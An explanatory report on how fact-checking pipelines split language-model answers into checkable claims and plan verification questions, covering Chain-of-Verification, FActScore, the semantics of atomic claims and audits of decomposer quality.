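# Splitting draft answers into checkable claims and planning verification questions

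## From a draft answer to a list of checks

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes an answer a word or part of a word at a time, and the result reads smoothly whether or not it is true. One way to catch errors is to treat the answer as a draft. A program lists the claims in the draft, checks them one by one, and has the model rewrite the draft using the results. Some programs check the claims by asking the same model further questions, while others search Wikipedia or the web. All of them need the list first, so an error that is left off it can reach the reader uncorrected.

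A claim is a statement taken from the draft that can be true or false. The decomposer is the model or program that splits the draft into claims, and the verifier is the one that judges them. A single language model often does both jobs, with a different prompt for each.

### Why one verdict is too coarse

Common facts appear thousands of times in a model's training text, and rare ones only a handful of times. When a model hasn't learned a fact well, it seldom leaves the fact out. It writes something plausible instead, often a similar but wrong name, as Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) point out in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. Researchers call these errors hallucinations. The errors have the same tone as the true statements around them and are often in the same sentence.

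In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted how often a single sentence mixes supported and unsupported facts. They asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-backed PerplexityAI for biographies of 183 people. Annotators broke each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences carrying one piece of information each, and a second group compared every fact with English Wikipedia. ChatGPT's average biography had 7.9 sentences and 34.7 facts, or 4.4 facts per sentence, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. ChatGPT's share of supported facts fell from 80% to 16% as the people became rarer in training text, and in all three systems the share was lower in the later part of a biography than in the opening. Min and colleagues suspect that openings contain the most frequently repeated facts, such as nationality and profession, and that early mistakes lead to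 later ones.

A single verdict on a long answer hides how much of it is right. Under a strict rule, an answer with any false claim scores zero, so a biography with two thirds of its facts right gets the same score as one with a tenth right. A middle label such as "partly supported" is of limited help because annotators disagree about where it begins. Longer answers are also more likely to fail the strict rule. If each of 30 claims had an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole answer would be free of errors only about one time in five.

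Developers still report factual accuracy both by claim and by response. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) scores answers to prompts that resemble real ChatGPT traffic. In its chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 12.9% of GPT-4o's claims are incorrect and 20.6% of its responses contain a major error, compared with 4.5% and 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking. Neither figure can be calculated from the other, because the claim figure includes minor errors and the response figure doesn't. A model can also improve more on one measure than the other. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), as quoted by thezvi in *GPT 5.5*, found the new model's individual claims 23% more likely to be correct. The newsletter writer karozieminski puts the improvement for whole answers at only 3%, because GPT-5.5 makes more claims in each one.

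Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, use an invented sentence as an example: "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, was a mathematician and philosopher, but he was English and not a food critic. A single verdict of "false" is correct but doesn't show which parts of the sentence need fixing. Checking four separate claims (French, mathematician, philosopher, food critic) gives two passes and two failures, which shows an editor what to remove. Wanner and colleagues add that it is easier to find evidence for one part of a sentence than for all of it.

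### The four steps of Chain-of-Verification

Chain-of-Verification, which Dhuliawala and colleagues built at Meta AI and ETH Zürich, is a clear example of a model checking its own draft. It uses the same language model for every step and no search engine.

1. The model answers the request as it normally would. This is the draft.
2. Given the request and the draft, the model plans verification questions, whose answers it can later compare with claims in the draft.
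3. The model answers the questions, and the pipeline compares those answers with the draft.
4. The model writes a revised response from the draft, the questions and the answers.

In the paper's opening illustration, a user asks for politicians born in New York. The draft lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg, among others. The plan includes questions about where each of them was born. The answers are Chicago, Queens and Boston, so the revised list keeps Trump and omits the other two.

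For the second step, Dhuliawala and colleagues worked with Llama 65B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, so they taught it the task by example. The prompt for biographies shows three worked cases. Each contains the request ("Tell me a bio of" some person), a passage from the answer, and a list of facts from the passage, each paired with a question that would test it. The prompt then presents a new passage for the model to continue the pattern. The questions don't have to follow a template. For a sentence that dates the Mexican-American War to 1846–1848, a suitable question is "When did the Mexican American war start and end?"

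A whole biography made the prompt too long, so the pipeline fed in the biography one sentence at a time and collected questions for every fact the model found in each. The other tasks did not need this. For biographies, the planner sees each sentence without the ones before it. It can still identify "she", because the request names the person, but not "the film" if the title appeared in the previous sentence.

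The model therefore splits the draft into facts and writes the questions in a single step, on one line of output. This is efficient, but it means that nobody examines the list of facts on its own. The experiments score the revised answers and don't measure what share of the draft's facts received a question. In the politicians example, the draft also describes Bloomberg as a former mayor of New York City and Clinton as a former secretary of state, and the plan tests neither description. Birthplace was the sensible thing to ask about for that request, but if one of the job descriptions had been wrong, no question would have checked it.

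A question can also fail to test its claim because it concerns a different event. To explain how answers are compared with the draft, Dhuliawala and colleagues use a passage that mentions "the 1845 U.S. annexation of Texas". The planned question is "When did Texas secede from Mexico?", and the pipeline is supposed to flag the answer, 1836, as inconsistent with the passage. Both dates are correct, since Texas broke away from Mexico in 1836 and the United States annexed it in 1845. Revising the draft based on this result would delete a true date.

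The paper's main experiments vary the third step. In the "joint" version, the model writes the questions and answers in one prompt that includes the draft, which can lead it to repeat its mistakes. The "two-step" version answers the questions in a separate prompt without the draft, and the "factored" version answers each question in its own prompt. "Factor+revise" adds another prompt per question, in which the model compares the original fact with the answer and labels the fact consistent, inconsistent or partially consistent.

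A model often gets a fact right in isolation after getting it wrong in a list, which is the reason for asking again. On questions about people of a given profession born in a given city, about 17% of the names in Llama 65B's drafts were correct, while it answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly. The two percentages measure different things, since a reply that places Clinton's birth in Chicago counts as a correct answer even though Clinton was a wrong entry in the list. Still, the gap shows that the model often had the information needed to remove a wrong name.

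The gains were large for 2023, but the list answers also lost correct names. On the same questions, the two-step version raised precision from 0.17 to 0.36. Wrong names per answer fell from 2.95 to 0.68, and right names fell from 0.59 to 0.38. The second drop is more than a third of the correct names, though Dhuliawala and colleagues call it relatively small. The results were better for biographies, where factor+revise raised the share of supported facts from 55.9% to 71.4% while the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. This means each biography had roughly nine supported facts both before and after, while unsupported facts fell from about seven to three and a half.

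### Checking claims against retrieved evidence

A model that checks its answers from memory is limited by what it remembers, and how well it does varies. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that a second-pass self-check was informative in one setting, but in another its usefulness depended on the model and, for some models, on the wording of the prompt. Later work has tried training instead of prompting. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) describes models of 2 to 12 billion parameters fine-tuned on worked examples of verification built from trivia questions.

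The other family of pipelines checks claims against sources outside the model. Min and colleagues automated their Wikipedia comparison this way. InstructGPT splits each sentence of a biography into atomic facts, a retrieval system fetches five passages from the person's Wikipedia page, and a language model is given the passages and the fact, followed by the question "True or False?" With ChatGPT as the verifier and no passages, the estimated share of supported facts in InstructGPT's biographies was 82.1%, compared with 42.5% by human count. Adding the passages lowered the estimate to 47.6%.

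These pipelines mostly test statements, whereas Chain-of-Verification tests answers to questions. Each statement must therefore make sense without the text around it, so that a search engine can use it. The grading prompts in OpenAI's GPT-5 card have one instance of the model o3 list the factual claims in a response, each as a self-contained sentence with names in place of pronouns. It skips fiction, repetition and anything irrelevant to the user's prompt. The example in the prompt splits two sentences about Barack Obama into six claims, with "44th President" and "from 2009 to 2017" on separate lines. Other instances of o3 then take the claims in batches of ten, run up to three web searches per claim, and mark each one true, false or unsure.

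OpenAI clearly expected claim extraction to go wrong sometimes. It gives the verifier the original response along with the claims, warns that a claim may be badly extracted, and tells the verifier not to count an error if the evidence contradicts the claim but not the response. This can keep a garbled claim from counting as an error, but the verifier isn't asked to look for claims that the decomposer left out. OpenAI's human validation of a related grader, the one for production traffic, doesn't cover omitted claims either, because people judged only claims that the grader had extracted. They agreed with the grader on 75% of those claims.

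### What FActScore measures

Min and colleagues gave their count a formal definition, and much later work uses it or argues with it. Let $y$ be a response, $\mathcal{A}_y$ the list of atomic facts in it, and $\mathcal{C}$ a source of knowledge such as Wikipedia. The score of the response is

$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}_y}\mathbb{1}[\,\mathcal{C}\text{ supports }a\,]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 when the source supports the fact and 0 when it does not, so $f(y)$ is simply the supported share. The score of a model $\mathcal{M}$ is the average over a set of prompts $\mathcal{X}$, leaving out those it declines to answer:

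$$\text{FActScore}(\mathcal{M})=\mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\left[f(\mathcal{M}_x)\mid\mathcal{M}_x\text{ responds}\right]$$

The definition rests on three assumptions, and Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because the pair comes reasonably close to meeting them.

1. Whether the source supports a fact is beyond debate. Annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of labels, depending on the system. About 70% of the disagreements they examined came from facts that really were debatable, such as whether a man famous for a metal detector he only commercialized "is an inventor".
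2. Every fact weighs the same. "She is a singer" counts as much as an invented criminal conviction would.
3. Pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. Wikipedia mostly obliges, though its pages disagree on the year Tim Fischer became Australia's ambassador to the Holy See.

A claim can also be true even if the source used to check it doesn't support it. Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 claims about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support, and found support for three.

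Wanner and colleagues point out a further, unstated assumption, that the list $\mathcal{A}_y$ is complete and faithful to the text. Without it, the same Babbage sentence can receive very different scores. Split into its four claims, the sentence scores 2/4. If the decomposer returns only "Charles Babbage was a mathematician", the score is 1/1. If it returns "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician" and "Charles Babbage was a philosopher and food critic", both items are false and the score is 0/2. Adding "Charles Babbage was an engineer" to the full split, which is true but not stated in the sentence, raises the score to 3/5.

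Four other terms come up whenever researchers measure decomposers and verifiers:

- Entailment holds between two texts when the truth of the first makes the second true. The Babbage sentence entails "Charles Babbage was French", so that claim is a faithful extraction, and a false one.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that deserved the flag. If a verifier flags ten claims as unsupported and eight of them are, its precision is 80%.
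- Recall is the share of the items deserving a flag that received one. If the draft held sixteen unsupported claims, those eight hits make 50%.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of true claims a verifier passes and the share of false claims it rejects. Passing all of 90 true and 10 false claims earns 90% plain accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy.

Min and colleagues use FActScore to measure "factual precision", the share of a draft's claims that are accurate. The score doesn't account for what the draft omits, so a model can raise it by writing less. Their example is a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate line by line but never explains how she came to be queen.

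In FActScore's 2023 human evaluation, annotators checking against Wikipedia found support for 42.5% of InstructGPT's facts, 58.3% of ChatGPT's and 71.5% of PerplexityAI's. Two years later, OpenAI ran FActScore's biography prompts on newer models. With browsing off, 3.7% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4o and 24.2% for o3 (*Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*). With browsing on, the rate fell to 1.0% for gpt-5-thinking and 5.7% for o3 (*Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*). These results aren't directly comparable with the 2023 figures, because OpenAI had o3 check claims against the whole web, but the improvement is hardly in doubt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test on harder material, conversations in which users had reported a factual error. The test measures whether the new response contains any error and whether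 it repeats the reported one. Astra makes substantially fewer errors there than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Four claims, four checks

Here is the Babbage sentence as a planner might handle it, with one question per claim.

| Claim | True? | Verification question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles Babbage was French. | No | What was Charles Babbage's nationality? | English |
| Charles Babbage was a mathematician. | Yes | What was Charles Babbage's main academic field? | Mathematics |
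| Charles Babbage was a philosopher. | Yes | Did Charles Babbage write on philosophy? | Yes |
| Charles Babbage was a food critic. | No | What reviews of food, if any, did Charles Babbage publish? | None known |

The nationality question is easy because it doesn't reveal the drafted answer and has a single short reply to compare. The occupations are harder, and writing even this small table takes three decisions.

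A pipeline can check every claim or only those relevant to the user's request, as OpenAI's claim-listing prompt does. If the user asked about the history of computing, a relevance filter might skip the claim about food criticism as a harmless aside, even though it is one of the two errors.

Splitting an answer also requires deciding how large each claim should be, which researchers call granularity. If a verifier rejects "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician", the rejection doesn't show whether the nationality or the profession is wrong. Philosophers and linguists have theories of what an atomic claim is, but Min and colleagues' prompt only asks for "independent facts" and gives worked examples. When their annotators revised InstructGPT's splits by hand, they divided facts further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%, so the model's claims were more often too small for them than too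 large.

The wording of the questions also matters. "What was Charles Babbage's occupation?" would cover three of the four claims at once, but the reply "mathematician and inventor" would leave undecided whether he was a philosopher. "Which restaurants did Charles Babbage review?" assumes he was a food critic and could lead the model to invent a restaurant, so the question in the table includes "if any". The philosophy question states the drafted claim and asks for a yes or no, which is precise but makes it easy for the model to agree. In the two 2023 papers, Dhuliawala and colleagues preferred open questions to yes/no ones, while Min and colleagues preferred "True or False?" to generated questions. Both had measurements to support their preference.

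## What counts as one claim

Researchers were splitting texts into small units of meaning long before anyone used such units to check language models. In *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, Nenkova and Passonneau (2004) wanted to grade news summaries against summaries of the same stories written by several people. They needed a unit that annotators could recognize in different wordings, and they called it the summarization content unit. It is no bigger than a clause, and they deliberately did not define it in terms of meaning. Annotators identify the units by lining up similar sentences from different summaries and marking the parts that share content.

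One example uses four sentences about the men accused of bombing a Pan Am jet over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988. All four mention the accusation, but only three give its year, so the annotators made two units, "two Libyans were officially accused of the Lockerbie bombing" and "the indictment of the two Lockerbie suspects was in 1991". If all four had given the year, the annotators would have had little reason to separate it, because they divide units where the summaries differ. Even without a definition, the procedure was reliable. When the two authors annotated the same summaries separately, their agreement was 0.81 on a scale where anything above 0.67 counts as good.

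Min and colleagues borrowed the idea for FActScore's atomic facts, which carry one piece of information each. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, keeps this definition. But a fact-checker usually has a single draft, with no overlapping texts to show where one piece ends and the next begins, so the worked examples in the prompt have to set those boundaries. Schmidt and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, describe an atomic fact as the smallest indivisible factual statement, expressing one relation or attribute, but still ask what counts as one.

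Wanner and colleagues took a stricter definition from philosophy. In lectures published in 1918, Bertrand Russell held that the simplest facts are properties of individuals or relations between them. Wanner and colleagues count events and states as individuals, as well as people and places. Each claim gives one property of an individual ("Michael Collins is retired") or one relation between two ("Bel-Air is in California"). They split the 21 example sentences from Min and colleagues' prompt this way by hand. "Song Kang-ho was born in Gongju, South Korea in 1967" becomes five claims, one of which is that Gongju is in South Korea.

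These claims aren't independent, although Min and colleagues ask for "independent facts" in their prompt. Being born in 1967, for example, entails being born. Ludwig Wittgenstein had a similar theory that required elementary statements to be independent, but colours were a problem for it. A spot that is red all over can't also be blue, so "it is red" and "it is blue" depend on each other, even though both look simple. Wanner and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring only that each item on the list be a claim made in the sentence.

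Other recent definitions depend on what the claims are for. *PACE* (2026), whose prompt extracts facts for a personal knowledge base, treats an atomic fact as one unit worth storing and keeps closely connected details of an event together. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026), which tests models on spatial relations, calls a claim atomic if one independent fact from the source is enough to decide it. If the source puts a chair to the left of a table, "the table is to the right of the chair" is atomic, because it only reverses the recorded relation. A claim that follows from two recorded relations is not atomic, so the same sentence can be atomic with one source and composite with another.

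### One medal, three claims

Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, give an example that these definitions treat differently: "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986." "She" is Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer. A decomposer could keep the sentence as one claim or split it into three, one each about her medal, the venue and the date. The *PACE* rule would favour keeping it whole, and the Russellian one would split it.

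Event semantics, the theory of meaning behind Wanner and colleagues' splits, makes it possible to see what a split removes. The philosopher Donald Davidson proposed in 1967 that action sentences contain a hidden reference to an event. Maienborn (2011), in *Event semantics*, explains the proposal with Davidson's own sentence, in which Jones butters the toast in the bathroom with the knife at midnight:

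$$\exists e\,[\text{butter}(\text{Jones},\text{toast},e)\wedge\text{in}(e,\text{bathroom})\wedge\text{with}(e,\text{knife})\wedge\text{at}(e,\text{midnight})]$$

The formula reads "there is an event $e$ such that $e$ is a buttering of the toast by Jones, and $e$ was in the bathroom", and so on. If the full formula is true, it stays true when any of the last three conditions is deleted. For example, if Jones buttered the toast in the bathroom at midnight, Jones buttered the toast. Later "neo-Davidsonian" versions also put each participant in a separate condition, so that "Jones did it" is a relation between Jones and the event. Every condition is then a property of one thing or a relation between two, which is the Russellian shape.

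For the medallist, let $M(e)$ mean that in event $e$ Jansson competes and wins a medal, and let $C(e)$ mean only that she competes. Let $A(e)$ mean that $e$ took place at the European Athletics Championships, and $Y(e)$ that it took place in 1986. The original sentence is

$$\exists e\,[M(e)\wedge A(e)\wedge Y(e)]$$

Now split it into "Jansson was a medallist", "Jansson competed at the European Athletics Championships" and "Jansson competed in 1986". Each claim has an event variable of its own:

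$$\exists e_1\,[M(e_1)]\;\wedge\;\exists e_2\,[C(e_2)\wedge A(e_2)]\;\wedge\;\exists e_3\,[C(e_3)\wedge Y(e_3)]$$

The original sentence entails all three claims, but they don't entail it, because they don't require $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ to be the same event. If Jansson's only medal came from a national championship in 1984, and she finished seventh at the European Championships in 1986, all three claims would be true but the original sentence would be false.

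The claims have to refer to the same medal win, as in "Jansson's medal win took place at the European Athletics Championships" and "Jansson's medal win took place in 1986". Repeating the medal in each claim isn't enough, because "Jansson won a medal at the European Athletics Championships" and "Jansson won a medal in 1986" are both true of someone who won a European medal in 1982 and a national one in 1986. The second Lockerbie unit also refers to a specific event. Its words in the summaries are only "in 1991", but Nenkova and Passonneau had the annotator write a label that restored what the date refers to, "the indictment". Wanner and colleagues likewise write "His study of theater occurred at Chung-Ang University".

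This repair works best for things that happen once. "Alfred Hitchcock's death occurred in 1980" is clear, but "Jansson's medal win" is ambiguous if she won several. "Jansson's 1986 medal win" would identify the event, but it puts the date back into the claim about the venue. It also isn't always clear what counts as one event. Maienborn discusses a proposal that two events are the same if they occupy the same space and time, along with Davidson's example of a metal ball that rotates while it becomes warmer. Under that proposal, the rotation and the warming would be one event. If the ball rotates quickly and warms slowly, that event would have to be both quick and slow, and it would follow that the ball rotates slowly. Williams (2020), in *Events in semantics*, warns that the analyses used to support event semantics systematically allow unsound inferences unless we give up some ordinary assumption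 about events or meaning.

A draft can mix up people in the same way as events. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph about "Dick Hanley" that combines facts about a football coach and a swimmer of that name. Wikipedia supports every atomic fact, so the paragraph gets a FActScore of 100%, even though the person it describes never existed.

Claims that do keep the connection can fail together. If Jansson never won a medal, the claims about where and when she won it cannot be true. Min and colleagues' annotators marked such claims "irrelevant", a label they also used for facts unrelated to the prompt. About 14% of InstructGPT's facts got this label, mostly because they depended on an earlier unsupported fact. These facts count against the score, so a draft can lose several points for one invented event.

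### Is a sentence the sum of its claims?

Many pipelines assume that a sentence is true exactly when all of its claims are. The prompt in *CLATTER* (2025) has the model mark a text as supported if a document entails every component, and as unsupported otherwise. That rule is safe only if the sentence entails each claim and the claims together entail the sentence. In a worked example, *CLATTER* splits "A blue motorcycle parked by paint chipped doors" into five atomic facts, one of which, "the doors are paint", doesn't follow from the sentence.

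Some common words cause trouble more regularly. The sentences below are about an invented athlete called Lind.

| Wording | Sentence | Tempting split | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| because | The race started late because the track flooded. | The race started late. The track flooded. | A power cut caused the delay. |
| only | Only Lind won a medal. | Lind won a medal. | Two others won medals too. |
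| first | Lind was the first Swede to win the race. | Lind is Swedish. Lind won the race. | Another Swede won it earlier. |
| most | Most of Lind's medals are gold. | Lind has medals. Lind's medals are gold. | One of her five medals is bronze. |
| negation | Lind did not win a medal in 1986. | Lind did not win a medal. | She won one in 1988. |
| reported opinion | A columnist called Lind a cheat. | Lind is a cheat. | The columnist was wrong. |

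Splitting a sentence that contains "because", "only" or "first" produces claims that are too weak. They can all be true while the sentence is false, so the checker can pass an error. Splitting a sentence that contains "most", a negation or a reported opinion adds a claim that the sentence doesn't entail, so the checker can reject a correct sentence. DecompScore, Wanner and colleagues' measure of decomposition quality, counts the claims that the original sentence supports, so it can detect an added claim but not a missing connection.

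"Because" is the easiest to repair, with a third claim: "the flood caused the late start". This claim states a relation between two events, so it fits the Russellian definition. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has the model list such relationships before it splits a sentence. They include cause, time order, comparison, negation and attribution.

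A sentence with "only" or "first" needs a claim about everyone else, such as "no other athlete won a medal". That claim is neither a property of one individual nor a relation between two, and checking it takes a complete list of medallists rather than one article about Lind. Superlatives like "highest-grossing" have the same problem and also go out of date. An example sentence from Wanner and colleagues calls *The Host* (2006) the highest-grossing film in Korean history "at the time". Their hand-made split drops those words, so a verifier with a current box-office table could reject the claim even though the original sentence is correct.

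"Most of Lind's medals are gold" has to stay one claim, because it compares two totals and can't be split into claims about single medals. If $G$ is the set of Lind's gold medals and $O$ the set of her other medals, the sentence means $|G|>|O|$.

Negation reverses the rule about dropping details. "Lind won a medal in 1986" entails "Lind won a medal", but "Lind did not win a medal in 1986" doesn't entail "Lind did not win a medal". In symbols, with $M(e)$ now standing for a medal win by Lind, $\neg\exists e\,[M(e)\wedge Y(e)]$ leaves open whether $\exists e\,[M(e)]$. A decomposer that shortens claims by removing dates and places will therefore introduce errors in negative sentences. Williams's chapter deliberately leaves out negation and quantifiers such as "most", so the rule was not meant to cover these cases.

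The usual way to handle a reported opinion is to keep the attribution in the claim, as Wanner and colleagues do in "Her work is described as whimsical". They are less careful with a sentence reporting that people have described Miller as the architect of "Trump's controversial immigration policies". Their split includes "Trump's immigration policies are controversial" as a plain fact, although "controversial" may be the opinion of the people describing Miller.

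The decomposer in *TRUST Agents* (2026) returns claims with a logical formula and, where needed, a list of causal links, so it doesn't have to treat every sentence as a list joined by "and". This helps with "or", since "either the flood or the power cut caused the delay" doesn't entail either explanation on its own. But the formula can't restore information lost in splitting the sentence. The paper's example, "The policy reduced unemployment and increased wages in 2024", may become separate claims about unemployment, wages and the time period. Requiring all three to hold doesn't establish that wages rose in 2024.

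Nobody seems to have a general way to guarantee that splitting a claim into atoms preserves its truth. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion that ensures this in the work it covered. It adds that even a split that preserves truth can lose what a reader would infer. For example, "Lind took a banned drug and won the race" suggests that Lind took the drug before winning, and perhaps won because of it, but neither inference follows from the separate claims "Lind won the race" and "Lind took a banned drug."

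### Sentences, triples and questions

A claim doesn't have to be a sentence. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) compares several forms of claim using the statement that France's population, excluding overseas departments, is 64.5 million in 2026. A triple has a subject, a relation and an object, and a qualifier adds a detail to a triple. The question-answer row below is an illustration added for this report.

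| Form | The population statement in that form |
|---|---|
| Sentence | In 2026 France had 64.5 million people, not counting its overseas departments. |
| Triples | (France, has population of, 64.5 million); (France's population of 64.5 million, excludes, overseas departments); (France's population of 64.5 million, recorded in, 2026) |
| Triple with qualifiers | (France, has population of, 64.5 million), with the qualifiers "time: 2026" and "excludes: overseas departments" |
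| Question-answer pairs | What is France's population? 64.5 million. What year is the figure for? 2026. What does the figure exclude? Overseas departments. |

If only the year is wrong, the whole sentence is false and scores zero, which Liu and colleagues consider unfair to the correct parts. With separate triples, only the one about 2026 fails. However, "France has a population of 64.5 million" now has no date and no exclusion, so a source that includes the overseas departments will appear to contradict it. The other two triples keep the connection by repeating the figure in the subject, much as "Jansson's medal win" does, so all three fail if the figure is wrong.

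In the form with qualifiers, the central triple takes the place of the event variable, and each qualifier adds a condition to it. Liu and colleagues count the triple and each qualifier as one unit, so a wrong year makes one of the three units wrong. The verifier receives all three together and marks the wrong part. This is a sensible compromise, but the scoring is odd when the figure is wrong. If the verifier marks only "64.5 million", the year and the exclusion still count as supported, although they describe a false population figure. Qualifiers also can't modify other qualifiers, which makes some longer sentences hard to represent.

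Question-answer pairs are the closest to a plan of verification questions. Liu and colleagues mention QASemConsistency, a system that writes the parts of a statement as such pairs. But the pairs can lose the connection between details as easily as sentences do. The answers to "Where did Jansson win a medal?" and "When did Jansson win a medal?" could both match the draft but refer to different medals. "In which year did Jansson win her medal at the European Athletics Championships?" ties the date to the venue, but assumes that she won a medal there.

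### Requirements that conflict

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, also started from Russell and wrote down what annotators should look for. They applied the rules to 500 Chinese question-answer pairs and obtained 4,956 claims. Their four requirements, which recur under different names in other work, are:

- Indivisible: no one can break the claim into simpler claims without losing meaning.
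- Faithful to the draft: the claim has enough information to avoid conflict or ambiguity with the original.
- Verifiable: the claim is a fact worth checking, not common knowledge or a subjective opinion.
- Standalone: a reader can judge the claim without the surrounding text.

The medallist sentence may already be indivisible under the condition "without losing meaning", because it loses meaning when a decomposer splits it into three unconnected claims. Wanner and colleagues would split it further, though both groups cite Russell.

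Making a claim standalone usually adds information to it. In "She won a medal", a verifier can't tell who "she" is. "Ann Jansson won a medal" may still be ambiguous, since other people can share the name. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer, won a medal" identifies her but adds her nationality and sport. Gunjal and Durrett give a longer version that includes her date of birth and her club, Hammarby IF. A report of the medal might mention neither, and a strict verifier would then reject a true claim. They recommend choosing the wording that the largest number of documents would support.

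Making a claim standalone can also make it less faithful to the draft. Gunjal and Durrett note that George Town could be in the Cayman Islands or Malaysia. If the draft mentions only "George Town" and the decomposer adds "in Malaysia", the claim becomes easier to look up but includes a detail that wasn't in the draft. If that detail is wrong, the verifier will attribute the decomposer's error to the draft.

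Very small claims are often not worth verifying. Wanner and colleagues' hand-made splits include "He has music", "She has work" and "Miller has been described". One of the fifteen claims in the Hitchcock split is that his death occurred "on the 29th day of a month". These claims are all faithful to their sentences, but few sources would state them and no reader would want to know them.

Filtering for verifiable content has the opposite risk, because it can discard facts along with opinions. Zhang and colleagues' annotators first classified 2,907 whole sentences, labeling 2,484 as facts, 258 as opinions and 64 as instructions, and then split only the facts. This removes "Stephen Hawking is the greatest scientist in history", as intended. But an annotator could also reasonably class "I think the iPad 10, which came out in 2019, is very good value" as an opinion, and then nobody would check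 the release date, which is wrong by three years.

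## Audits of the claims that decomposers produce

A decomposer can spoil a check even when the draft is accurate, by adding something, leaving something out or writing a claim nobody can interpret. Researchers measure how often this happens by comparing the claims with the draft, without judging whether either is true. If a draft calls Charles Babbage French, a decomposer that changes this to "English" fails the audit, because it has removed the error that the verifier was supposed to find.

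### Reading the claims by hand

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of estimating a model's confidence in each part of a long answer. The results depended on sound claims, so two of the authors read 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 answers. Three answers were biographies, and the rest were about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. One claim misreported its answer, and 13 were accurate but needed the surrounding text to make sense. The readers also noticed three claims in the answers that the decomposer had missed.

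The results are excellent overall, with 99.8% of claims faithful and 96.8% able to stand alone. But each answer had about 27 claims, so the average answer contained nearly one that couldn't stand alone and might be misinterpreted in a search or a fresh prompt. The sample was also small, at fifteen answers, and the readers were checking their own pipeline.

In a similar audit of *VetScore* (2026), a system for checking answers to veterinary questions, its developers read the claims extracted from 120 randomly chosen segments of text and found problems in 11 segments. In five, a claim differed slightly in meaning from the original text. Three weren't fully split, two left a pronoun or similar reference unresolved, and one produced uninformative claims. None of the 120 had an invented claim or an omission.

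In 2023, ChatGPT already split sentences into claims much as people did. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) compared ChatGPT's claims with human annotations for 277 sentences worth checking. ChatGPT and the annotators produced the same number of claims for 211 sentences, and the wording of those claims was similar, with a word overlap of 0.88. Of the other 66 sentences, ChatGPT wrote more claims than the annotators for 48 and fewer for 18.

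Capable models therefore rarely invent claims when they split text. Decomposers differ more in how finely they split and how much they leave out, and measuring those differences takes more text than is practical to read by hand.

### Counting supported claims

DecompScore, the measure that Wanner and colleagues proposed, automates part of the audit by reusing FActScore's machinery. A language model judges whether a text supports each claim, but the text is now the sentence that the claim came from instead of a Wikipedia passage. Let $D$ be a decomposer, $Y$ a set of passages, $D(y)$ the claims that $D$ extracts from passage $y$, and $s_a$ the source sentence of claim $a$. Then

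$$\text{DecompScore}(D)=\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}\;\sum_{a\in D(y)}\mathbb{1}[\,s_a\text{ supports }a\,]$$

This is the average number of supported claims per passage. It isn't a percentage and has no upper limit.

Wanner and colleagues used the biographies that Min and colleagues had released, 500 from each of twelve models, and changed only the decomposer. Their own Russellian prompt draws on the 21 sentences they had split by hand. Another prompt comes from WiCE, Kamoi and colleagues' 2023 dataset of Wikipedia claims. Two other methods use a grammatical parse of the sentence. One gives the language model both the sentence and its parse. The other, PredPatt, extracts claims from the parse by rule and uses a model only to turn them into natural English.

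| Decomposer | Claims per biography | Share that the source sentence supports | DecompScore | FActScore of the biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russellian prompt | 43.5 | 96.0% | 42.3 | 33.0% |
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 31.7 | 35.3% |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 86.0% | 29.2 | 24.1% |
| Prompt with a parse | 28.1 | 93.9% | 27.1 | 33.8% |
| WiCE's prompt | 20.2 | 98.1% | 20.0 | 33.0% |

All figures are averages over the twelve models, so the columns don't multiply out exactly.

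The last column should be constant, since the biographies never changed. Instead, it varies by 2.3 points among the prompted methods and is another nine points lower with PredPatt. PredPatt turned a sentence about someone's two degrees into the claim "The bachelor possessed a master's degree", and a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil". Few Wikipedia articles would support either claim, and FActScore counts unsupported claims against the model that wrote the biography.

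PredPatt also changes how the models rank. GPT-4's biographies score highest and ChatGPT's second with every prompted decomposer, but with PredPatt, GPT-4 falls to third, behind ChatGPT and the much weaker Alpaca 65B.

The WiCE and Russellian prompts both average 33.0% because their disagreements about individual models happen to cancel out. WiCE's prompt also produces fewer than half as many claims. GPT-4 scores 54.8% with WiCE's prompt and 51.1% with the Russellian prompt, while Alpaca 13B scores 35.1% and 38.9%. The gap between the two models is therefore nearly 20 points with WiCE's prompt and 12 with the Russellian one. Anyone comparing two models by FActScore needs to use the same decomposer for both, and even then the size of the difference depends partly on which decomposer they choose.

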